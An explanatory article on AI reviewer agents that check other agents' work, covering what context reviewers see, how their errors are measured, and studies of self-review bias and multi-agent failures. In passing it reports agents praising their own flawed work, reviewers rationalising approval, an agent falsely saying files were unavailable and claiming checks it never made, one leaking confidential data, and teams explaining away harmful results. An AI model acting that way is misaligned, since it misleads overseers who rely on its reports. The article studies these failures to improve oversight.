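# Reviewer agents that judge AI output without seeing how it was made

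## What a reviewer agent does and what it is shown

A reviewer agent is an AI system that checks another AI system's work. It may accept the work, reject it, or list what is wrong with it. Developers use reviewers on computer code, mathematical solutions, search results and whole applications. The reviewer usually sees only part of what the other system had. Researchers disagree about whether it should see the finished work alone, the full record of how it was made, or the evidence without the other system's explanation.

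### Agents, producers and reviewers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Interacting includes creating files and delegating tasks to other agents. In practice, an agent is a language model plus ordinary software that lets the model search the web, run code or keep notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" to mean these tools and the code that connects them to the model.

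The producer is the agent, or chain of agents, that makes a piece of work, and the reviewer is the agent that judges it. The artifact is the finished work the producer hands over, such as a report, a code change or a proof. The production context is everything the producer had or made while working, including instructions, sources, tool results, reasoning, assumptions and discarded attempts.

Suppose a pipeline has to report how fast a company's sales are growing. A research agent reads ten sources. An analyst agent takes first-year sales of 40 million from one source and second-year sales of 50 million from another, and computes growth of 25%. A writer agent drafts a report around that figure, and a reviewer agent sees only the report. The analyst assumed, without saying so, that both sources used the same currency, but the first gives euros and the second dollars. At a steady rate of 1.25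 dollars to the euro, the two amounts are equal, so sales did not grow. The producer here is the whole chain of researcher, analyst and writer, and the assumption about currency is part of the production context.

The usual reason for using a separate reviewer is that producers judge their own work too leniently. In a March 2026 account of agents that build complete applications, an engineer at Anthropic reported that agents grading their own work praised it confidently even when a human would call it mediocre. Separating the roles did not fix this by itself, because the reviewer is also a language model and tends to be generous. In early runs it found real problems, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. But the engineer rewrote the reviewer's instructions over several rounds to make it more sceptical, and found this far easier than making a producer critical of its own work.

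On one request, for a tool to make video games, the full system of planner, producer and reviewer cost more than twenty times as much as a single agent, but the single agent's game did not respond to the keyboard. After moving to a stronger model, the engineer judged the reviewer "unnecessary overhead" for tasks that the producer already did reliably alone. So whether a reviewer is worth adding depends on how hard the task is for the producer being used.

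Another, simpler reason to use reviewer agents is the volume of code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year, and human reviewers could no longer keep up. Once agents reviewed nearly every pull request (a proposed change to shared code), the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These figures don't measure how many of the comments were right. OpenAI also runs an automatic reviewer on every internal pull request.

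### What a reviewer returns

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) sorts a reviewer's output into a result (a score, ranking or label), an explanation of it, and feedback on how to improve the work. Feedback generally requires a more capable model, because the reviewer has to propose concrete changes as well as assess quality.

Real systems mix these. In Anthropic's sample program *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), the reviewer answers PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL and adds feedback, and the producer tries again until it gets a PASS. What counts as a fault depends heavily on how the review instruction is worded. This one allows a PASS only if the reviewer has no further suggestions, so in the sample run the reviewer sent back a data structure whose core algorithm it called correct and asked for error handling, type hints and documentation.

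Other reviewers return a list of faults. A sample security reviewer in Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives a prioritised list with a file, line number and recommended fix for each item, and is told to say so if it finds nothing. Scores are also common. The application builder described above used several, each with a hard threshold, and work failed if any score was below its threshold.

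A bare score can be hard to act on. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, ran a scoring reviewer on 180 attempts at command-line tasks, chosen so that every task had both successful and failed attempts. Of the 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Their own reviewer gives one of five graded verdicts:

- "verified", if every required check holds on conclusive evidence;
- "supported", if every check holds but some of the evidence is limited;
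- "partial", if no check fails but some could not run;
- "unverified", if a check breaks down, or if the only evidence is the producer's recorded tool calls;
- "refuted", if conclusive evidence contradicts something the task requires.

Most review instructions don't let the reviewer report that it could not tell, for example when it must either approve or reject the output.

### What a reviewer can be shown

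You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the simplest kind of review as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

The reviewer $J$ takes the work under review $x$ and some accompanying material $C$, and returns a verdict $\hat{y}$. Whoever builds the pipeline decides what goes into $C$, and the reviewer cannot add to it. Counting the work itself, a pipeline can pass five kinds of thing:

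- The task specification, meaning what the user asked for. Without it a reviewer can tell whether a report hangs together, but hardly whether it answers the question.
- The artifact. In the sales example this is the report with its 25%.
- The sources and tool results: the ten documents, or for a programming task the output of a test run. These are evidence, material that shows the state of the world or of the sources independently of what the producer says. The euro and dollar signs are here.
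- The producer's reasoning, along with any summary, justification or claim of success. Together these make up the producer's account. The analyst's account might consist of 50 divided by 40, with no word about currency.
- Live access to the environment, so that the reviewer can open files, run programs, query a database or search the web for itself.

A trace is the recorded sequence of a producer's reasoning, actions and tool results, so it mixes evidence of what happened with the producer's own account of it. A reviewer given the whole trace sees both. The trace may also omit something that matters, because it covers only what the producer did and looked at. For example, an agent can record that it saved a file while the file on disk is empty. Sun and colleagues therefore give their system the task, the trace, the final answer, the workspace as the producer left it and, where one exists,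 a snapshot of the workspace from before the run.

### Common arrangements

Most reviewers in use or under study fit one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Task | Artifact | Sources and tool results | Producer's reasoning | Live access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review in the same session | yes | yes | yes | yes | if the producer has it |
| Separate reviewer with task and artifact | yes | yes | no | no | no |
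| Artifact-only review | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Reviewer that reads the trace | usually | yes | as the trace records them | yes | no |
| Reviewer with tools | usually | yes | can fetch them | varies | yes |

Self-review takes the least effort, because the user only has to ask the model to check what it has just written. The model still has the whole session in its context. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, puts a typical production session at more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a typical artifact at 5,000 or fewer.

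A separate reviewer starts with an empty session. In Anthropic's sample program, the producer returns its "thoughts" and its response separately, and the program forwards only the response and the original task. In artifact-only review, the reviewer gets only the artifact and a review instruction, without the original task. Song instructs the reviewer to check whether the artifact is factually accurate, internally consistent, complete and suited to its intended setting, and whether the audience could misread it.

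These two arrangements are easy to confuse because people call both a "fresh" or "independent" review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, calls withholding the task "information restriction" and treats it as a separate variable. The first version of that paper still mislabelled two of its ten review conditions on these points, and Song corrected them after going back to the experiment's code. A comparison between a "fresh" reviewer and another kind may change two things at once.

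*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains small teams of language models to solve problems together, using a reviewer that reads the producer's reasoning. In its mathematics task, a solver proposes a solution and a verifier judges it, for at most two rounds. The verifier's prompt begins with a statement that the model belongs to an expert team, followed by the problem and its teammates' outputs so far, including the solver's step-by-step working. The prompt then instructs the verifier to review the solver's latest solution critically and check each step, formula and conclusion for accuracy, completeness and logical consistency. The verifier, which has no calculator, must end with "approve" if every step and the final answer are correct, or "reject" if it detects any issue. In some of the experiments, the solver and the verifier are the same model under different prompts.

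In the same paper's search task, the verifier instead reads the team's past search queries and the passages they returned, then decides whether the team knows enough to answer. One question asked which county a racing driver was born in. The verifier saw that the passages named the town, Greenfield in Indiana, but not the county, so it sent the team back to search again.

The formula above doesn't fully describe reviewers with tools, because they can add to $C$ while they work. You et al. describe this as a loop. At each step $t$, the reviewer takes an action $a_t$, such as opening a file, and gets an observation $o_t$. It then updates what it knows, $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$, and gives its verdict from the final state. They require at least one step to obtain evidence, test a specific point, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check, so extra votes alone don't count. Anthropic's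 application builder easily meets this requirement, because its reviewer clicked through the running program in a browser as a user would. One stage of the build had 27 criteria to test.

Whether a reviewer has tools is a separate choice from whether it sees the producer's account, so the last row of the table is marked "varies". In its guide to subagents, Anthropic suggests asking for a fresh reviewer that can read the code but does not see the earlier discussion. Access can also be partial. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026), one reviewer starts with partial evidence and may ask for a single hidden portion of the execution record before it has to decide.

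### Counting a reviewer's errors

A reviewer can go wrong in two directions. A false pass is a faulty artifact that it accepts. A false alarm is a sound artifact that it rejects, or a fault it reports that is not there. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 reports, of which 20 contain a serious error:

| | Faulty reports | Sound reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 12 | 6 (false alarms) |
| Reviewer accepts | 8 (false passes) | 74 |

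Precision is the share of rejections that were right: 12 out of 18, or 0.67. Recall is the share of faulty reports that the reviewer caught: 12 out of 20, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.60}{0.67 + 0.60} \approx 0.63$$

If the reviewer accepts the sales report with its 25% growth, that counts as one of the eight false passes. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a reviewer that accepted every report would be right 80% of the time and catch no errors. F1 is also flawed because it gives precision and recall equal weight, although a false alarm may only require another look while a false pass releases an error.

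Measuring recall requires knowing where the faults are, so experimenters often plant them. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song planted five errors in each of 30 artifacts and counted individual faults rather than whole artifacts. The artifact-only reviewer reported an average of 4.5 faults per artifact, of which 1.4 matched a planted error and 3.1 did not. It missed 3.6 of the five planted errors. Its precision was 31.5%, its recall 27.1% and its F1 28.6% (Song averages over artifacts, so the rounded counts do not reproduce the percentages exactly). A program matched the reports to the planted errors by location and keywords, so a genuine fault that nobody planted would count as a false alarm and lower the measured precision.

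Papers also differ on which outcome they call "positive". The table above treats a faulty artifact as the positive case, so false passes lower recall. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels 516 agent runs and parts of runs the other way round, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 1 is the positive case, as is usual, a false pass lowers precision instead. Reviewers with tools averaged an F1 of 0.72 on this benchmark, which was 0.13 higher than reviewers without them, but this F1 is not directly comparable with one that measures how well a reviewer finds faults.

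## Why errors pass a reviewer that sees only the finished work

A reviewer can miss an error because nothing in the finished work shows it, because the reviewer doesn't know what the work was supposed to achieve or checks only its surface, or because the error lies between two steps that different agents checked separately. A more capable reviewer helps with only some of these problems.

### Errors that leave no mark on the artifact

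In the sales example, the analyst unknowingly divided dollars by euros. If another company had the same two sales figures, both in euros, the same division would give the writer the same 25%, and the two reports could match word for word. A reviewer that sees only the text can't tell which report is wrong.

Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Write $t$ for the text of the report, $F$ for a faulty process behind it and $S$ for a sound one:

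$$\frac{P(F \mid t)}{P(S \mid t)} = \frac{P(t \mid F)}{P(t \mid S)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(S)}$$

The rightmost term is the odds of a fault before anyone reads the report. The fraction next to it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a faulty process yields this text than a sound one does. If both yield it equally often, the ratio is 1 and reading the report doesn't change the odds. In that case, if one in ten reports of this kind mixes currencies, there is still a one in ten chance that this one does, however carefully the reviewer reads it.

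A reviewer that sees only the text must therefore reject these faulty reports as often as it rejects sound reports with the same text. If it catches 80% of the faulty reports, it also rejects 80% of the matching sound ones. A smarter model would face the same limit, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two.

The ratio is rarely exactly 1. If the second source had given yen instead of dollars, growth would have come out at thousands of percent, and the reviewer would probably have noticed. Mixing up dollars and euros is harder to notice because they are close enough in value to give a plausible answer. A producer that is careless about currencies may also make visible mistakes. The reviewer may also remember roughly what the company sold, though that is evidence from outside the artifact.

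The reviewer could require every report to state its currencies. That helps if the writer has to go back to the sources to find out. But if the analyst assumed that everything was in euros, the writer may just add "all figures in euros", and the reviewer again can't tell the faulty report from the sound one.

Current systems make errors of this kind. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files and tools had to work together on legal, commercial, security and other tasks. Each agent acted for its own person or organisation, and the models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one antitrust task, the lead agent wrote in its finished work that it had not reviewed an expert report and a sales spreadsheet because nobody had provided them. Both files were with other agents that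 the lead had never contacted. The statement would read the same if the files had been unavailable, so a reviewer needs the logs to tell the difference. A research paper that reports an experiment nobody ran poses the same problem.

Sometimes the fault is in how an agent behaved, and the finished work doesn't show it. In another of these runs, two agents negotiated over a breached service contract and filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the incident during the negotiation, and it scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

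### How much a better reviewer can gain

The harm these errors do depends on how common they are. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 artifacts are faulty, and the fault is visible in only 10 of them. The reviewer catches 80% of the visible faults. It rejects 10% of everything else, because it can't tell an invisible fault from sound work. It therefore rejects 8 visibly faulty artifacts, 1 invisibly faulty one and 8 sound ones, and accepts the other 83. Of those 83, 11 are faulty, or 13.3%, compared with 20% without review.

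The table compares this reviewer with three possible improvements. The decimals are long-run averages.

| Arrangement | Visible faults accepted | Invisible faults accepted | Sound work accepted | Faulty share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original reviewer | 2 | 9 | 72 | 11 of 83 (13.3%) |
| A reviewer that catches every visible fault | 0 | 9 | 72 | 9 of 81 (11.1%) |
| Two independent reviewers with the same view, who must both accept | 0.4 | 8.1 | 64.8 | 8.5 of 73.3 (11.6%) |
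| The original reviewer, with evidence that makes half the invisible faults visible | 3 | 4.5 | 72 | 7.5 of 79.5 (9.4%) |

Perfect skill on visible faults brings the faulty share down by only about two percentage points. No reviewer with the same view can do better than that. With $u$ invisible faults and $s$ sound artifacts, the lowest share it can reach is

$$\frac{u}{u+s} = \frac{10}{10+80} \approx 11.1\%$$

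The false-alarm rate cancels out of this formula because false alarms remove invisible faults and good work at the same rate. Extra reviewers only move the share closer to 11.1%, and each one rejects more good work. In the table, adding the second reviewer raises the number of false alarms from 8 to 15.2. Even that result assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes, and separate reviewers may well miss the same errors.

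Evidence that exposes half of the invisible faults lowers the best possible share to 5 in 85, or 5.9%. The reviewer in the last row is no more skilled than the original one. It still misses a fifth of the visible faults and accepts just as much sound work.

This comparison depends heavily on the even split between visible and invisible faults. If 18 of the 20 faults were visible, the original reviewer would let through 7.0%. Perfect skill would cut that to 2.4%, while evidence that exposed half of the invisible faults would cut it only to 6.1%. Experiments with planted errors, such as Song's, can't show which split is realistic, because the experimenter chooses the errors.

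The last row of the table also assumes that a reviewer will use the evidence it gets. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for this in a study of single agents that look for the causes of computer outages. When these agents went wrong, they had often never seen the relevant evidence, either because they didn't examine the right part of the system or because they couldn't yet tell what would matter. They rarely ignored evidence they had. But these agents were investigating, and a reviewer reading a finished report may behave differently.

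### When the reviewer doesn't know what the work was for

Some errors are obvious only to a reviewer that knows the assignment. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a system that solves school mathematics problems. John goes to market with $10,000 and buys three goats at $500 each and two cows at $1,500 each, and the question is how much he spent. The agent correctly worked out $4,500, but then subtracted it from $10,000 and gave $5,500 as its final answer. The subtraction is right, so a reviewer that sees only the solution could check every line and find nothing wrong. It would need the question to see that the agent had given the amount John had left instead of the amount he spent.

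Programs have the same problem. ChatDev is a system that imitates a software company, with agents as programmer, reviewer, tester and executives. A user asked it for a version of the word game Wordle without a fixed word list, but it wrote a program with one. Most people would expect a fixed list in a word game, so it looks like a mistake only to someone who knows what the user asked for.

A reviewer that hasn't seen the assignment can still catch errors such as faulty arithmetic. But when work passes its checks, people may mistake that for approval of the whole work.

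Giving the reviewer the task is an easy fix, and it is enough for John's goats. It doesn't help with the currency error, because the user presumably asked how fast sales were growing and the report answers that question. The reviewer may also get the wrong version of the task. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents frequently changed the user's constraints when they handed part of a job to another agent, for instance by dropping a price ceiling or an approval requirement. A reviewer that sees only the changed version will approve work that breaks the original instructions.

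### Surface checks

Reviewers also miss faults that they have enough information to find. Cemri and colleagues studied this in the most detail. They collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for running teams of agents, on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read about 150 of the traces closely and listed the failure modes they found. Three annotators then labelled small batches and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed, which left 14 modes. (Their Cohen's kappa reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.) OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set, with a kappa of 0.77 against the experts.

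Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2% of all the failures that the model labelled, and incorrect verification made up 9.1%. These are shares of failures, not runs, since the 14 percentages add up to about 100.

Many of the reviewers checked only superficial things, such as whether the code compiled or whether any "TODO" comments remained, even though their instructions asked for thorough checks. ChatDev produced a chess program that passed such checks without being tested against the rules of chess, and it had bugs that made it unusable.

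ChatDev's code reviewer had the user's request in its prompt, and the rules of chess are well known, so missing information doesn't explain this failure well. A similar case from MetaGPT, another framework, suggests what went wrong. One of the tests checked that a knight could make a legal move, from b1 to c3, but a program that let every piece move anywhere would also pass. The tests did not properly check that the program refused illegal moves.

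Cemri and colleagues then changed ChatDev to see whether better checking would help. Its success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, a gain of five tasks. The main text describes the change as a check of the high-level objective, but the appendix describes a loop that runs until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirms that all reviews are satisfied, or until it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra rounds of work. A smaller change, which included telling the tester to look for edge cases specific to the task, raised the rate to 34.4%. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the loop raised the score by less than two percentage points, from 89.6%.

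A separate verifier did not always help. In a second experiment, on 200 school mathematics problems, a problem solver, a programmer and a verifier replaced a pair of agents. With GPT-4, accuracy went from 84.75% to 85.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. With GPT-4o, it rose from 84.25% to 88.83%. The original pair did at least as well with both models when given a clearer prompt, with a section telling the producer to verify its own solution.

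Systems with explicit verifiers, such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, had fewer failures overall than the other systems. This is weak evidence for adding a verifier, because it rests on 30 traces per system and the systems worked on different tasks. When MetaGPT and ChatDev ran the same tasks with the same model, MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures as ChatDev, which has dedicated phases for review and testing, but 60 to 68% fewer failures of other kinds.

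Most of these runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or models of similar age, all of which are now old. Jha and colleagues applied the same 14 labels to newer models in 2026:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

This label separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other. However, these were single agents checking their own work, so the figures don't measure how well a separate reviewer does. Part of the gap also comes from the label's definition, because it applies when an agent approves an erroneous output, and a failed run nearly always has one.

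In more recent work on agents that check each other, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent in any of their runs that went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although some redid calculations. One lead agent filed its work with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", but it had fetched none of the four itself and relied on text that another agent had quoted. Checks on other agents' claims happened only where the rules of the exchange enforced them, for example through a program that compared two outputs and returned a failure if they differed. Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged the runs largely automatically, so they may have missed exceptions, and they don't estimate how common each failure is.

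### Errors between steps

An error can survive even when every agent checks its own step correctly. In the sales example, the research agent can confirm that it copied 40 million and 50 million accurately from the sources, the analyst can confirm that 50 divided by 40 is 1.25, and the writer can confirm that the report gives the analyst's figure. But no agent has the job of checking whether the two sales figures are comparable, a question that concerns the handoff from research to analysis.

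*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that turned a lack of evidence into confidence. Five arrangements of agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6 without web search, answered 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. One question was whether the Bills, an American football team, would win a game by more than 7.5 points. Four arrangements answered 50%, favoring neither outcome. The fifth was a pipeline in which a researcher passed its findings to an analyst, who passed them to a forecaster. It answered 25%, but the Bills won by more than 7.5 points.

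According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything of substance, and the forecaster committed to a number once a polished analysis existed. This is their interpretation of a single question, which they picked because the arrangements disagreed on it, and one result can't show that 25% was a bad forecast. The pipeline also had the best average score of the five arrangements, though none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

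In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding reviewers would close such gaps. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them.

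The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Review did not reliably close this gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. In each version, a programmer could not finish its part until the reviewer approved it. Srinivasan and colleagues then told the reviewers to judge each part by its effect on the safety and performance of the whole system, but this did not reliably work either. The agents shared a workspace and could run commands in it, so lack of access doesn't obviously explain the result.

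Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed it to change any file. The most reliable arrangement was to have both a lead and a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people are slower to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, so they found fewer of its harmful results. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

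A regression on the sepsis runs tested this explanation. Teams with a safety lead caught 26 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams. Only 6 points of that difference remained after controlling for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours account statistically for 76% of the gain. The safety specification by itself added 15 points, of which 14 remained after the same controls. It seems to work differently, by making the programmers more cautious within their own parts.

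One reason for caution is that a low score may reflect a decision to save money rather than an unnoticed error. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gap ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one of the five models. All of the models were versions of Claude. Still, the sepsis result suggests that a reviewer's assignment can matter as much as what it can see. A reviewer that approves parts one at a time may never test the whole, even if told to keep it in mind.

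### One verifier for each level of the task

A safety lead makes one agent responsible for the whole. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose a more systematic division of the checking. They borrow the V-model from software engineering, which pairs every stage of design with a test of the same scope. Their system has three verifiers:

- The unit verifier compares the result of one step with the instruction for that step.
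- The integration verifier compares the combined results with the plan, for instance to see whether one step's output is the kind of thing that the next step needs.
- The acceptance verifier compares the final answer with the original request.

An ordinary program enforces the verdicts, so the producer can't ignore a rejection, and each rejection identifies the level where work must restart. Every verifier begins with fixed checks in ordinary code, which Afoud and Wu call gates, and may then ask a language model a question that code can't answer. The model receives the work and its own level of the specification, but never the producer's transcript. It has almost as little information about how the work was made as an artifact-only reviewer, but it can judge the work against the specification.

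In the programming example, a bug causes timestamps to lose their time zone. Fixing it requires changes to two files, one that writes timestamps and one that reads them. Each change passes its own tests, but together they break three other tests that relied on the old format. The unit verifier would accept both changes, but the integration verifier would reject the combination and send the work back to planning.

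The integration verifier could catch the currency error if the plan required both sales figures to be in the same currency and the research agent passed the currencies along with the numbers. It could then compare the currencies without calling a model. If the plan doesn't mention currency, the integration verifier is no better able to catch the error than the reviewer of the finished report.

Afoud and Wu have so far tested only part of the design. Their pilot left out the integration verifier because its tasks were questions that an agent answers by looking up a chain of facts, with nothing to assemble at the end. In one run, the missing verifier might have caught an error. The second step of the plan returned a person's name, and the third step was then to find who had explored the east coast of that "region", which led to the answer James Cook. The unit checks passed this answer because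 it was of the expected type and appeared in a passage that the agent had retrieved. A check that the third step had received a region would have stopped the chain there.

The pilot consisted of 47 runs on five questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Agents without verification answered none of their ten questions, while agents with it answered eight of ten and declined the other two. The ten were the same five questions asked twice, and Afoud and Wu describe the second pass as an exact repeat of the first. The verified agents also had extra controls, including one that stopped them from repeating the same action, and these alone might explain the difference. More importantly, no agent in the pilot gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot did not test whether the verifiers would catch one. Informal runs with larger models did produce such answers, and a model acting as judge rejected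 some of them after they had passed every gate.

One result bears on how the steps fit together. Runs that followed a plan succeeded in 1 of 12 cases, while runs that treated the question as a single task succeeded in 12 of 15. Afoud and Wu say this is expected from their design, since the plan split the work and nothing checked how the pieces fitted together. But planning also divided the twelve allowed actions among about four subtasks, leaving roughly three for each, the minimum for a search, a reading and an answer. The planned runs might therefore have done badly even with such a check.

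## The case for showing reviewers only the work

VReAct's verifiers never receive the producer's transcript. Supporters of that choice argue that the transcript would make a reviewer worse because it contains the producer's mistakes along with whatever made them look reasonable, and the reviewer may pick up both.

In the sales example, a reviewer that follows the analyst's working reads 40 million, then 50 million, then a correct division, so the obvious thing to check is the division. A reviewer that sees only the report has just the claim that sales grew by 25%, and it may be more likely to check where the number comes from and which currency was used. Song compares this with human practices such as peer review by scientists who did not run the experiment, which exist because people are biased toward their own work.

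People who later use a manual or a design document won't have the conversation that produced it. A reviewer that has seen the conversation can mentally fill a gap in the text without noticing the gap.

### Why the production context might mislead

One suggested cause is anchoring, the pull of early information on later judgments. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives the example of a user who tells an agent that cached data is leaking between customers and asks it to fix the cache key. The agent edits the code, adds a test, runs the tests and declares the fix correct. The slides warn that an agent's diagnosis anchors its re-check of its own work, so here the agent might never check whether the key was the only problem. The argument is plausible, but neither the slides nor Song measures anchoring in reviewers directly.

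There is better evidence that models are lenient toward their own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one test, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. It gave the rating in the same response as the patch, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the user presented the patch. The software project's own tests showed which patches worked.

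When the model rated patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. Broken patches received most of the increase in ratings. In one security test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve unsafe code that it had written after following instructions hidden in the files.

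Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just generated, and in the coding tests it often disappeared when the patch came from another model. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

These results support opening a new session for the review. They give much less support for withholding the production context, because a reviewer in a new session can still read a transcript. Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the transcript and the action together into a new context.

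A self-review that finds little isn't necessarily lenient. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each review their own drafts, with opposite outcomes. The paper's most likely explanation is that Claude had already caught most of its errors while writing, since it spent 86.2 seconds on each task, compared with 38.5 for Codex.

The remaining cause is the length of the production context. Song cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that models use material in the middle of a long input less well, and a study of 18 models whose performance fell as inputs grew. Anthropic bases most of its best-practice advice for Claude Code, its programming agent, on the same problem that as a session fills up, the model may forget earlier instructions or make more mistakes. This is a reason to give a reviewer less to read, but a brief selection of evidence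 would also keep the input short.

### The self-correction blind spot

Song also relies on a finding about how models treat an error when it appears in the user's words or in their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error in both places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

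Tsui measures the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A blind spot of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. On school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when the error was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot on those problems is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 0.97.

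The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models and three sets of problems, which ranged from trivial sums to harder mathematics containing real mistakes by language models. None of the 14 was run as a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Two closed models also had large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

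Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", were almost absent from the ordinary instruction datasets. The median example had none, compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% with no training. On the school problems, it raised average accuracy from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% that models reached when the error was in the user's message.

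A fresh session presents the model's own error as someone else's, so it ought to remove the blind spot. Song gives this as a reason for artifact-only review but did not measure the effect. Tsui's setting also differs from review, because the models were continuing an answer and had not been asked to check it. If a single "Wait" recovers most of the lost corrections, an explicit request for review in the same session might recover many of them too.

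The 64.5% figure also doesn't measure the share of errors that a fresh look would fix. When Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of mistakes they had the knowledge to catch. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, in which case a new session wouldn't help.

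Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. The leading models now reason before they answer, so this argument for a fresh session is probably weaker than it was. But the lenient ratings that Khullar and colleagues measured persisted in reasoning models, so the two effects shouldn't be treated as one.

### Fresh-context review in practice

Advice to programmers already assumes that reviewers should see only the work. Anthropic recommends that users have a new agent review the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, before they accept a task as done. This reviewer gets the diff and the criteria for judging it, but not the reasoning behind the change. In its guide to subagents, Anthropic presents it as an advantage that the reviewer doesn't know which trade-offs the producer considered, which approaches it rejected and what assumptions it made. This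 ignorance is also a disadvantage, because the reviewer wouldn't know that the analyst had made an assumption about currency.

Slides from the University of Texas list as a common misunderstanding the idea that sharing the producer's diagnosis helps a reviewer check a fix faster. They recommend instead giving the reviewer a recorded copy of the change, an instruction that states the acceptance criteria, and read-only access to the code. A second set, UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, summarises the principle as "evidence, not history". It cautions that a new context is "not automatically smarter" and attributes its value to having no earlier choices to defend.

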